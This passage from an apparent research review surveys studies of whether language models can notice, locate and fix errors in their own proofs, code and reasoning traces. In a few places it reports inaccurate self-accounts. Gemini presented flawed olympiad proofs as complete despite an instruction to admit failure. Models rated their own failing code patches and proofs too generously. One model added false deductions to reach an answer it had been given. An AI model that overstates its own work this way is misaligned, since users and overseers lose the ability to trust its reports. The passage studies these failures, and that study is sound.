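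The gap also varies with model size. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define it in nearly the same way as Shafayat and colleagues. They give more weight to the outputs a model itself rates highly, then subtract the model's ordinary accuracy from the resulting accuracy. In small models, the gap was zero or negative. Adjusted for each model's room for improvement, the gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training. On sudoku, where checking a full grid just means looking for repeated digits, only the largest models had a noticeable gap.

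*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* describes a test of whether Qwen2.5-1.5B was better at telling valid reasoning from invalid than at producing it. The test used 51 AIME problems that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. The researchers set their criteria for a positive result beforehand, and the results met none of them. The model was very small, so a larger one might well have passed.

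### Recognising a fact without recalling it

The evidence for a gap is clearer for facts. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it when asked. With more training, most became about as good at supplying the facts as at confirming them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the original facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

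After the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but accepted both the old and new versions when asked to check each one. A model's acceptance of a statement is therefore weak evidence that it would reject an incompatible one.

Commercial models behave similarly on real facts. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a basketball score. Still, someone with two candidate scores would do much better by having the model check both than by asking it for the score. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve the model's recall.

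These results seem to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found almost no gap on trivia questions. The results probably differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer, while Song and colleagues had models select among their own answers, which rarely include the right one when the model cannot recall the fact.

Some flaws in proofs may have the same source. A model may misremember a theorem's conditions while writing but recognise the correct ones when it sees them. Reasoning for longer might not help the model recall them, just as it did not help with the basketball scores. But a prompt could ask the model to write out several possible versions of each theorem it cites and check them before using one. Such a prompt reveals nothing about the flaw, so an error that it prevents was avoidable.

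### Learning to check without learning to write

So far, the models that checked well could also solve at least some of the problems. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this need not be so. They study reward models, which developers use to score the answers of language models during training. One type gets its score from the probabilities of a language model itself. For a problem x and an answer y, the score is

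r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the language model after it has learned to score, π_ref is usually the same model before that, and β is a positive constant. The score is high if training has made the answer more likely than it was. The same network can thus judge answers and write them.

Such a model is a verifier with margin δ if, on every problem, it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Razin and colleagues show that a model can be such a verifier even though its total probability of writing a correct answer is at most exp(δ/β) times what it was before.

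This is because the score depends only on how much a probability has changed. We can build a new model from the original by multiplying the probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. The rescaling shifts all the scores on a given problem by the same amount, so correct answers still score exactly δ higher than incorrect ones, and the new model ranks answers perfectly. But if δ = β and the original model writes a correct answer one time in a billion, the new one does so fewer than three times in a billion. It would need roughly 250 million attempts for an even chance of a single correct answer.

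The researchers then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to score proposed Hamiltonian cycles. Each prompt described a network that had at least one such cycle. For each network, the model saw one ordering of the points that formed a cycle and one that did not, and learned to score the correct one higher. On new networks, it ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers had it write cycles itself, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

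This rules out one version of the third premise of the self-check argument, that a model which can recognise correct solutions must also be able to produce them. A model may be able to check a proof without being able to write one. It might still have been able to use what it recognises to withhold a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't test this, because the model only ranked cycles in pairs and never had to accept or reject a single cycle.

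It is less clear how far this applies to proofs. The theorem shows that a model with this split is possible, but not that such models are common. Pythia-1B had trained only on the checking task, whereas large reasoning models have trained extensively on solving problems. Also, a checker given a cycle has no missing steps to fill in, as it may when given a proof.

Dekoninck and colleagues have evidence that judging real proofs does not depend much on knowing how to solve the problem. They gave eight models a correct reference solution along with the proof they had to judge. If the models found flaws mainly by working out their own solution and comparing, the reference solution should have helped, at least on problems they could not solve. The changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7, and none was statistically significant. GPT-5's accuracy was 89.3% without the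 solution and 89.0% with it. Some models may have already known the solutions from their training data, which would weaken this evidence.

Evidence also suggests that the two abilities are connected. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. The models became about as good at solving problems when trained to judge as when trained to solve. The largest model averaged 38.4% across six benchmarks after training in judging and 38.9% after training in solving, and its answers after training in judging were about a quarter as long.

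Training in solving had a much less consistent effect on how well models judged another model's solutions. It hardly changed the smallest model's score, lowered the middle one's by 4.6 points, and raised the largest one's by 4.4.

So a model can turn skill at checking into skill at solving, which gives the third premise some support. But this took 1,000 steps of further training, and the question here is what a model could have done without that training. Chen and colleagues also discarded any problem on which all of a model's attempts were wrong, so the models learned to judge only on problems they could already sometimes solve.

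## Noticing, locating and correcting an error

A model can reject a flawed proof without knowing what is wrong with it. For example, it could answer "incorrect" to the short proof of the twin prime conjecture without examining the steps, because it recalls that the conjecture is an open problem and thinks a few lines adapted from Euclid are unlikely to settle it. We can therefore split self-correction into three parts. Noticing is saying that the proof is flawed. Locating is naming the first flawed step, in this case the claim that both numbers are prime. Correcting is replacing that step with a sound one, such as the weaker statement about their prime factors.

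Noticing, locating and correcting an error each support a different claim about the original error. A model that notices flaws, and does not reject sound proofs just as often, could have withheld the proof if it had made the same judgement before answering. A model that locates the faulty step and gives the right reason has the knowledge to reject it. A model that corrects the step could have written a better one under at least some conditions, though it may still be unable to prove the theorem, as with the twin primes.

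### Mistakes in short reasoning traces

The idea that models are bad at finding errors but good at fixing them comes largely from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They built a dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, from 2,186 reasoning traces by PaLM 2, a Google model of that year. Each trace is a numbered series of short steps on one of five tasks:

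- sorting words alphabetically
- tracking objects as people swap them
- working out an order from clues
- arithmetic in several steps
- closing a string of brackets in the right order.

In one trace, PaLM 2 sorts four words. It correctly puts "phone" before "ponderosa" but leaves "hypochlorite" out of the combined list. The trace therefore contains a mistake, even though its final answer has all four words in the right order.

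For the first four tasks, at least three people marked the first mistake in each trace. A program did most of the marking for the bracket task. The annotators had no special training, but the mistakes were plain enough to careful readers that agreement was above 0.97 on every task, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The researchers then asked five models to name the first mistake or say that there was none. They tried three kinds of prompt:

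- The model sees the whole trace and gives the number of the step.
- The model sees the trace up to each step in turn and says whether that step is correct.
- The model does the same but reasons in writing before each verdict.

GPT-4 did best, with an overall accuracy of 52.87% on the second prompt, but its results depended heavily on the prompt. Asking it to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy on the swapped-objects task from 65% to 91% and lowered it on the ordering-clues task from 68% to 10%. One failed check is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot locate an error. Prompts that asked for more verdicts also produced more false alarms on traces without a mistake.

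PaLM 2 wrote all the traces, so most of these tests were not self-checks. Tyen and colleagues caution that results for PaLM 2 on its own traces are likely to be biased. PaLM 2's best overall accuracy was 24.65%, less than half of GPT-4's. It may have scored lower because it was checking its own traces or because it was a weaker model, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Starting again from the wrong step

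For the second half of the study, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of its mistakes and tested whether it could correct them. Their method, backtracking, works as follows:

1. PaLM 2 writes a trace at temperature 0, which means that it always picks the most probable token.
2. The annotations supply the number of the first wrong step. If there is none, the trace stands.
3. PaLM 2 receives the original prompt and the trace up to the step before the mistake. It writes the next step again at temperature 1, which allows random variation.
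4. If the new step is identical to the old one, PaLM 2 tries again, up to a limit of eight attempts.
5. PaLM 2 continues from the new step to a final answer, again at temperature 0.

For comparison, the researchers also backtracked from a step they had picked at random.

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers that became right: true location | Wrong answers that became right: random location | Right answers that became wrong: true location | Right answers that became wrong: random location |
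|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Swapped objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Ordering from clues | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the error's true location helped on every task. But "can correct them" overstates the result, because more than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong even when PaLM 2 restarted from the right place.

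Backtracking also did harm. Some traces reached the right answer in spite of a mistake, and rewriting them sometimes led to a wrong one. If a model's original accuracy on the swapped objects is p, its accuracy after backtracking is

p(1 − 0.067) + (1 − p) × 0.439.

A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% falls to 92.8%. The break-even point is about 87%. This estimate is rough because the dataset has only 45 right answers for this task, and the 6.7% loss is three of them.

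During backtracking, PaLM 2 wrote the step again from the same preceding text, without seeing the wrong version or any criticism of it. The experiment therefore comes close to testing directly whether the model could have written a better step at that point, and in a fair number of cases it could. However, the procedure also discarded repeats of the old step, which nothing in the original run could have done.

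This experiment used PaLM 2's own errors, but models recover much more easily from errors that someone else has planted. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of small open models. On school word problems, three models derived from DeepSeek's R1 still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, although they did not correct the error in their reasoning.

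The same models rarely recovered from their own errors. Phan and colleagues report that they did so on at most 1.9% of all problems, or up to about 11% of the problems on which their reasoning had gone wrong. The rate for planted errors is far higher, partly because planted errors usually fall on problems the model can solve, while its own errors cluster on problems it finds hard. Fixing a planted error is therefore poor evidence that a model could have avoided an error of its own.

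### When the model can see the answer

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested whether models can easily locate errors in a solution when they have a correct one to compare it against. They used six models from before the spread of reasoning models, with 1,002 flawed solutions to primary-school word problems and 2,077 to harder problems.

GPT-4o named the first wrong step in 54.5% of the school solutions without the reference solution and 63.6% with it. On the harder problems, its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 43.7%, so the reference solution helped only a little in both cases. Picking a step at random would have been right 18.3% of the time on the school solutions and 9.5% on the harder problems, so GPT-4o had some ability to locate errors even without the reference.

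A reference solution often takes a different route from the flawed one. In one example, the flawed solution has six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference has three steps and no x, so there is little to compare until near the end. The researchers had each model first use the reference to correct the flawed solution, changing as little as possible, and then compare the corrected version with the flawed one. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder problems to 49.4%. The reference already contained the right mathematics, so part of the difficulty was matching it to the step that was wrong.

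Whether a model could solve a problem correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with whether it would locate the error in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved one step correctly when it worked on the problem alone. When it had to correct a solution with an error in that step, it left the error in place and added further false deductions to reach the correct final answer, which it had been given.

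### How far newer models have come

Reasoning models are much better than GPT-4 was at locating mistakes in the simple tasks of BIG-Bench Mistake. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It located 92% of the mistakes on the swapped objects and 91% in arithmetic, compared with 62% and 44% for GPT-4 when shown the whole trace at once. Accuracy rose from 17% to 74% on the brackets and from 35% to 51% on word sorting, the smallest improvement. Average accuracy over the five tasks rose from 40% to 77%.

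Errors in mathematical solutions are harder to find. ProcessBench, a widely used test, contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to problems ranging from elementary school to olympiad level (*NCV*, 2025). For each one, the model must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. High scores on ProcessBench do not carry over to proofs by strong models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. Llama-3.3-70B, which scores 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*.

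Pandit and colleagues report averages that combine performance on sound and flawed solutions. From these one can work out the separate rates when a model labels every step and its first "incorrect" counts as the location:

| Model | Sound solutions it accepted | Flawed solutions it rejected | Flawed solutions in which it named the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% |
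| o3 | 90% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% |

GPT-5 noticed nearly all the flawed solutions, but in about a quarter of them it pointed to the wrong place first. The experts counted every step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a model could get credit for rejecting a solution when it had objected only to a consequence of the error. The last column is the relevant one for judging whether the model recognised the step that went wrong.

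Locating errors also takes sustained reasoning. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements hardly helped the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

Three of the models also checked their own solutions. Each usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a checker could match the writer's score without finding a single error by marking every step correct, since it would then agree with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors less often in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to see.

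### Why whole proofs are harder

In the tests above, someone had already divided the solution into numbered steps. A proof in ordinary prose has no such divisions, and one sentence may contain several inferences. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compares such proofs with formal ones. In a formal proof, each statement has exactly one meaning and each lemma lists its assumptions and conclusion, so a checker can verify the lemmas one at a time. With a prose proof, a checker may have to consider the whole argument at once.

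One of their examples is a model's proof of a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The proof first shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The error is obvious when the two statements are side by side, but in a long proof the second can look like a restatement of the first. In the word-sorting traces, by contrast, a reader can compare each line with the few lines before it.

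Barkallah and colleagues had models rewrite proofs as separate blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check each block alone. They tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs from the First Proof project in which referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the original proofs and 66% when it used the blocks, a difference of about three errors. In both cases, about three quarters of its objections matched something the referees had found. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini searched 100 mathematics papers for errors that their authors had later corrected. It missed roughly 40% of them, even when the researchers pooled eight runs.

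A model may also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Kong and colleagues scored models' judgments of their university-level proofs, first by the verdict alone and then by whether the explanation also matched the experts' account of the error. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs but rejected only 55.1% with an adequate explanation, so about one in four of its correct rejections did not show that it had understood the flaw. In a self-check, a user who read only the verdict would count such a rejection as a success. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and newer ones may well do better.

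A model that finds an error must also judge how serious it is. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected expert marks from 0 to 7 for 435 model-written proofs of competition problems. They used these marks to develop an automatic grader, ProofGrader, based on OpenAI's o3. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 gave weak proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too many. Its average error across all proofs was 1.68 points, which fell to 0.96 with both the solution and the scheme. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without this material struggles to judge how much progress a proof makes towards a solution. Even ProofGrader often treated a fatal error, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler case, as a minor gap in the justification.

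Dekoninck and colleagues found earlier that a reference solution hardly changed models' verdicts on proofs. This seems to conflict with the result above, but their judges only had to say whether a proof was correct. A grader that gives 3 points to a proof worth 1 has badly misjudged it but is still right to reject it. A model checking its own work also needs to judge how serious a flaw is, because if it mistakes a fatal flaw for a small gap, it will try to patch a sentence when the proof needs a new idea.

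Some bias remained even with marking schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the scheme and the reference solution, yet it gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, while its marks for o3's proofs were about right. The o3 grader was also most generous to Gemini's proofs, but only by 0.31 points, so the proofs themselves explain at most part of Gemini's leniency.

A model can write proofs well and still grade them poorly. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems into correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect, without reference material. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time. The version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO scored 50.2%. Random guessing would score about 25%.

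Still, on 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more of the flawed proofs and explain why, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models. This is compatible with the weak link that Srivatsa and colleagues found, because a stronger model may be a better checker overall even though its success on a particular problem does little to predict whether it will find the error in a particular solution.

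### What it is worth to know where the error is

A few words such as "the error is in step 7" can save a model a great deal of work. The backtracking results give some idea of how much. On the swapped-objects task, where traces average about five steps, restarting from a random step corrected almost half as many wrong answers as restarting from the true location of the error. On the brackets task, where traces average about 25 steps, random restarts corrected less than a third as many as restarts from the true location. The relation to length is not exact across the five tasks, but in a long proof a random restart will seldom start at the error.

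The writing run had no such pointer, and nobody could have given it one, because the error did not exist until the model wrote it. To get the same benefit, the model would have had to doubt the faulty step unprompted or rework every step. Reworking every step takes more work and, as the losses in backtracking show, can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a model fixes a step after a user points to it, that shows the model can do the step, but not that it would have known to try again there.

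The evidence that the error was avoidable is stronger when the checking run locates the error by itself, because the model needed only the computation used for the check, not an outside hint. If the same model then corrects the step and completes the proof, it has shown that it could produce a sound proof given enough computation to write, check and revise.

A model can succeed at each step separately and still fail at the whole sequence. On the swapped-objects task, PaLM 2 located the mistake correctly in at most 55.7% of traces, and it corrected 43.9% of wrong answers when given the mistake's true location. If success at one step were independent of success at the other, PaLM 2 would locate the mistake and correct the answer in only about 24% of wrong answers without help.

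A user who wants to find out whether an error was avoidable should ask the model which step fails first and why before giving any hint. In the Putnam example, the blogger's separate question about n = 2 was already a hint.

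## What changes when the same model checks in a fresh context

A user can ask which step fails in the conversation that produced the proof or in a new one. Compared with the writing run, a check in a new conversation changes four things at once:

- The trace is gone. The checker does not see the working behind the proof, including any doubts the model recorded there.
- The proof is in the user's turn. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the model. The writing run puts the proof in the model's turn.
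- The task is to judge a proof instead of producing one.
- The token budget starts again, and the checker can spend all of it on a finished proof.

If the check succeeds, any of these changes could be the reason, and each implies something different about whether the original error was avoidable. If the extra tokens were the reason, the model might have caught the flaw if it had written more. If the request for a verdict was the reason, an instruction to check the proof before answering might have been enough. But if the check worked because the proof was in the user's turn, the model has knowledge that it does not apply to text in its own turn, and more tokens alone might not have helped.

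### The same error in the model's turn and the user's

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) varies only where an error appears. In one condition, a user asks for 1 + 1, the experimenter starts the model's turn with "The answer is 3", and the model continues. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. Neither version asks the model to check anything. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message but not when it was in the model's own turn.

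The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with a wrong answer
- 1,313 school word problems with worked solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error
- 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made.

Tsui tested 14 open models that do not write a reasoning trace and counted how often they reached the right answer despite an error. In another condition, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

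| Problems | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School word problems | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder problems | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Tsui calls the failure to correct an error in the model's own turn that it corrects in the user's turn the self-correction blind spot. Let P_m be the share of cases in which a model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own turn, and P_u the share when the same error is in the user's turn. Then

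blind spot = 1 − P_m / P_u.

The blind spot is 0 if the error's position makes no difference and 1 if the model corrects errors only in the user's turn. The averages for the word problems give 1 − 18.3/88.1, or about 0.79. The average blind spot across all models and problem sets was 0.645.

A model can have a large blind spot even if it corrects few errors anywhere. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 18.1% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 2.0% when it was in the model's own turn. That is a blind spot of 89%, but the model failed more than four fifths of the time in both cases.

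Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. None of these words reveals where the error is, so they meet the condition that the prompt could be written without knowing about the flaw. But because every answer in the benchmark is wrong, the results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct one.

Some evidence suggests that the blind spot comes from training data. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in datasets used to train chat models. The median example in five ordinary datasets had none, while the medians in two large collections of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On the word problems, its success with errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its success with errors in the user's turn fell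 from 65.2% to 55.6%. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to correct itself more often rather than to do better mathematics, especially as over 98% of the traces were not mathematical.

In another experiment, Tsui kept the text the same but changed the model's internal activity, a method called steering. Tsui computed the average difference in activity between reading an error in the model's turn and reading it in the user's, then subtracted three times this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed errors in its own turn. The model's success on the word problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, whereas a random change of the same size had no effect. The position of the text therefore affects whether the model corrects it. "Wait" barely changed the activity in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

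Moving an error to the user's turn also makes the model start a new reply, whereas an error at the end of the model's own turn comes where the model would normally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose turn the text is in from the effect of where it comes in the conversation.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Some Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without a trace and 84.3% with one. With "Wait" added but no trace, it scored 86.8%. Most of the provers discussed here are reasoning models, so the 64.5% figure does not apply to them.

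### Errors the model made itself

The experiments above used errors from other sources, but Tsui also tested on-policy errors, which the tested model made itself. Three small models, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were given their own mathematical and factual errors in the user's turn. They reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Both extremes come from Llama-3.1-8B, which corrected about 6 of its 138 mathematical errors in one dataset and 14 of its 130 factual errors.

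The blind-spot formula does not help here because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected, so P_m is zero. If a model corrected even one of these errors when it appeared in the user's turn, its blind spot would be 100%.

The 64.5% blind spot compares how often a model corrects the same errors in two positions. It shows that a model may fail to correct an error even though it knows enough to do so. The on-policy figure, 4.3% to 10.8% for these models, is the share of a model's actual errors that it can correct when a user presents them. This figure is more relevant to someone with a flawed proof, because the model really made the error in that proof. The blind spot does not show that about two thirds of a model's errors are avoidable.

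With the error in the user's turn, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer on 89.5% of the word problems with planted errors and 57.6% of the harder problems with other models' errors. For its own errors on ProcessBench, the figure was 6.4%. Part of the difference comes from problem difficulty, as in Phan and colleagues' experiment. When Tsui left out the two sources of olympiad-level problems, the figure rose to 12.5%, based on 64 errors.

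Tsui describes the on-policy result as a lower bound. A model that said "this is wrong" and then gave another wrong answer got no credit, although noticing the error would have been enough to withhold the answer. The prompt also did not ask the model to look for an error. But a model could succeed by solving the problem again without recognising what was wrong, so some successes may be lucky second attempts.

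The nine leading models in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's study did far better, but they were much stronger and saw each invalid step in isolation. We therefore cannot infer from the low figures for three small models how often a current model would find a flaw in its own proof when asked to check it.

### Rating code in the same conversation and in a new one

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked stronger models to judge their own work directly. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches, which are changes to a program meant to fix a reported problem, and rated how likely each was to be correct. Software tests then determined which patches worked. GPT-5 gave its ratings in three settings:

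- in a new context, with the patch in the user's turn
- in the same conversation, when the user asked for a rating after the patch
- in the same turn, immediately after writing the patch.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

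AUROC was 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 in the same conversation and 0.89 in the same turn. This means that when a working patch was paired with a failing one, the ratings put them in the wrong order about 1%, 8% and 11% of the time, respectively. Most of the decline came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches.

GPT-5 had to give a rating in all three settings, so the request to judge cannot explain the difference. The missing reasoning trace probably doesn't either, because the researchers report that the bias persists when they remove the reasoning behind a patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Claude's own turn. The ratings got worse only when a model judged its own work in its own turn.

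In a separate experiment, the researchers presented insecure patches to models in a new context. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the patch to the same model, another model or nobody. In the Putnam example, the blogger told o3-mini-high that its flawed solution was a contestant's. If these results carry over to proofs, that description probably had little effect on the grades.

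Khullar and colleagues agree with Tsui that models are worse at dealing with errors in their own turn, but they disagree about when this happens. Tsui found a large effect with errors the models had not written and almost none in reasoning models. In Khullar and colleagues' code experiment, the effect disappeared when another model wrote the patch, and it was present in GPT-5, a reasoning model. The results may differ because Tsui measured whether a model corrects an error unprompted, while the code experiment measured how it rates work when asked. A request for a rating may prompt the model to reconsider, much as "Wait" does.

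A high AUROC also does not guarantee the right verdict on a single piece of work. If a model rated every failing patch 7 and every working patch 9, its AUROC would be 1, but it might still call every patch correct.

### When a fresh session made little difference

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) measured how many errors a model finds in texts it wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, including programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. It reviewed the texts either in the session that had produced them or in a fresh session that contained only the text.

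Song scored each review by F1, which combines precision, the share of objections that match a planted error, with recall, the share of planted errors that the review finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the first version of the report, fresh sessions scored 37.2% and review in the same session scored 25.7%, but that comparison used only the first of three runs. In October 2026, Song published a new analysis that averaged over the runs. Fresh sessions then scored 28.6% and the same session 27.1%, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.26). Fresh reviews were more precise (31.5% against 26.2%) but found slightly fewer of the planted errors (27.1% against 28.3%).

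Song also disclosed several problems with the data:

- In the third run of same-session reviews, 92% of the descriptions of errors appear word for word in the script that created the result files. Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output and excluded the run. With that run included, the advantage of fresh sessions would be significant (p = 0.043).
- The records do not include Claude's raw output, so nobody can verify the remaining runs either.
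- Claude wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and many of its fresh reviews in English. The scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage. On the other hand, Claude may reason better in English.

Fresh sessions still did clearly better than a second review in the same session, which scored 21.7% (p = 0.004). The model could see its first review during the second, and a smaller share of the second review's objections matched planted errors. A fresh session is probably better for another review, although the difference in language affects this comparison too.

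The small difference between fresh and same-session reviews does not necessarily contradict the code experiment, where the effect appeared only when GPT-5 judged its own mistakes. In the review comparison, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the same-session reviewer was not judging mistakes it had made while writing.

A follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added reviews by other models. One fresh review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, finding 82 of 145 errors compared with 76 on the 29 texts where that comparison was possible. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. If only GPT-5.4 finds a flaw, that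 is not evidence that Claude could have avoided it.

The follow-up also compared which errors Claude's reviews found. On average, a fresh review and a same-session review both found 59.9% of the errors that either one found. This overlap was 52.2% for two fresh reviews and 61.8% for two same-session reviews. So there is no clear sign that a fresh session led Claude to find different errors.

Chance had a larger effect. In three runs with the same texts, fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 of the planted errors. A single check can therefore miss an error that the same model would find on another attempt.

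### Gemini's verdicts on its own proofs

Lemmata's *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader* describes a small test on real proofs. The blogger gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 12 problems of the 2024 IMO and the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, and instructed it to end with "A complete proof was not found" if it could not prove the statement rigorously. By the blogger's own grading, Gemini wrote three sound proofs and failed on nine problems. It admitted three of the failures and presented flawed proofs as complete for the other six.

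The blogger then gave Gemini each of the nine supposedly complete proofs in a fresh session and asked whether the proof was largely complete or had significant gaps. Gemini accepted all three sound proofs and rejected four of the six flawed ones. With only the instruction to abstain, Gemini had identified three of its nine failures, and the fresh check raised this to seven.

The blogger repeated the test on the 12 problems of the 2024 Putnam. Gemini reported failing on two, rejected two of its other proofs in a fresh session and accepted the remaining eight. The blogger thought seven of those eight were sound, but acknowledged that the true number might be five.

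Across both tests, Gemini rejected six of nine flawed proofs and none of ten sound ones. If its verdicts were unrelated to soundness, all six rejections would fall on flawed proofs only about 0.3% of the time, or 1.7% under the blogger's more cautious grading of the Putnam proofs. So Gemini could tell sound proofs from flawed ones to some extent. However, the blogger did not ask for the same verdict in the original conversations, so these results do not show whether a fresh session was necessary or asking about gaps would have been enough.

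Not every model benefited. On the olympiad problems, o3-mini-high also presented six flawed proofs as complete, but it rejected only one of them in a fresh session. This is consistent with the full marks it gave the flawed Putnam solution.

Gemini's mistakes show some limits of a fresh check. In one of the two flawed olympiad proofs it accepted, it found a gap but judged it not critical. In a proof it rejected, it correctly identified a logical flaw but still endorsed the wrong final answer.

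Losing the trace can also make a check worse. In one Putnam solution, Gemini approximated a sum by an integral and got the right answer without a fully rigorous argument. Its trace suggested that it knew this, but the final solution did not mention it, and Gemini accepted the solution in a fresh session. The model could have disclosed the weakness in its answer, but the self-check does not show this.

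A fresh session does not remove errors the model learned in training. When the blogger tried some unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of Gemini's proofs relied on a theorem that was not in the textbook it cited. The blogger asked about the theorem alone in a fresh session, and Gemini marked it correct. With web search turned on, Gemini marked it incorrect, but the search provided information that Gemini did not have when it wrote the proof.

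### Whether models favour their own proofs

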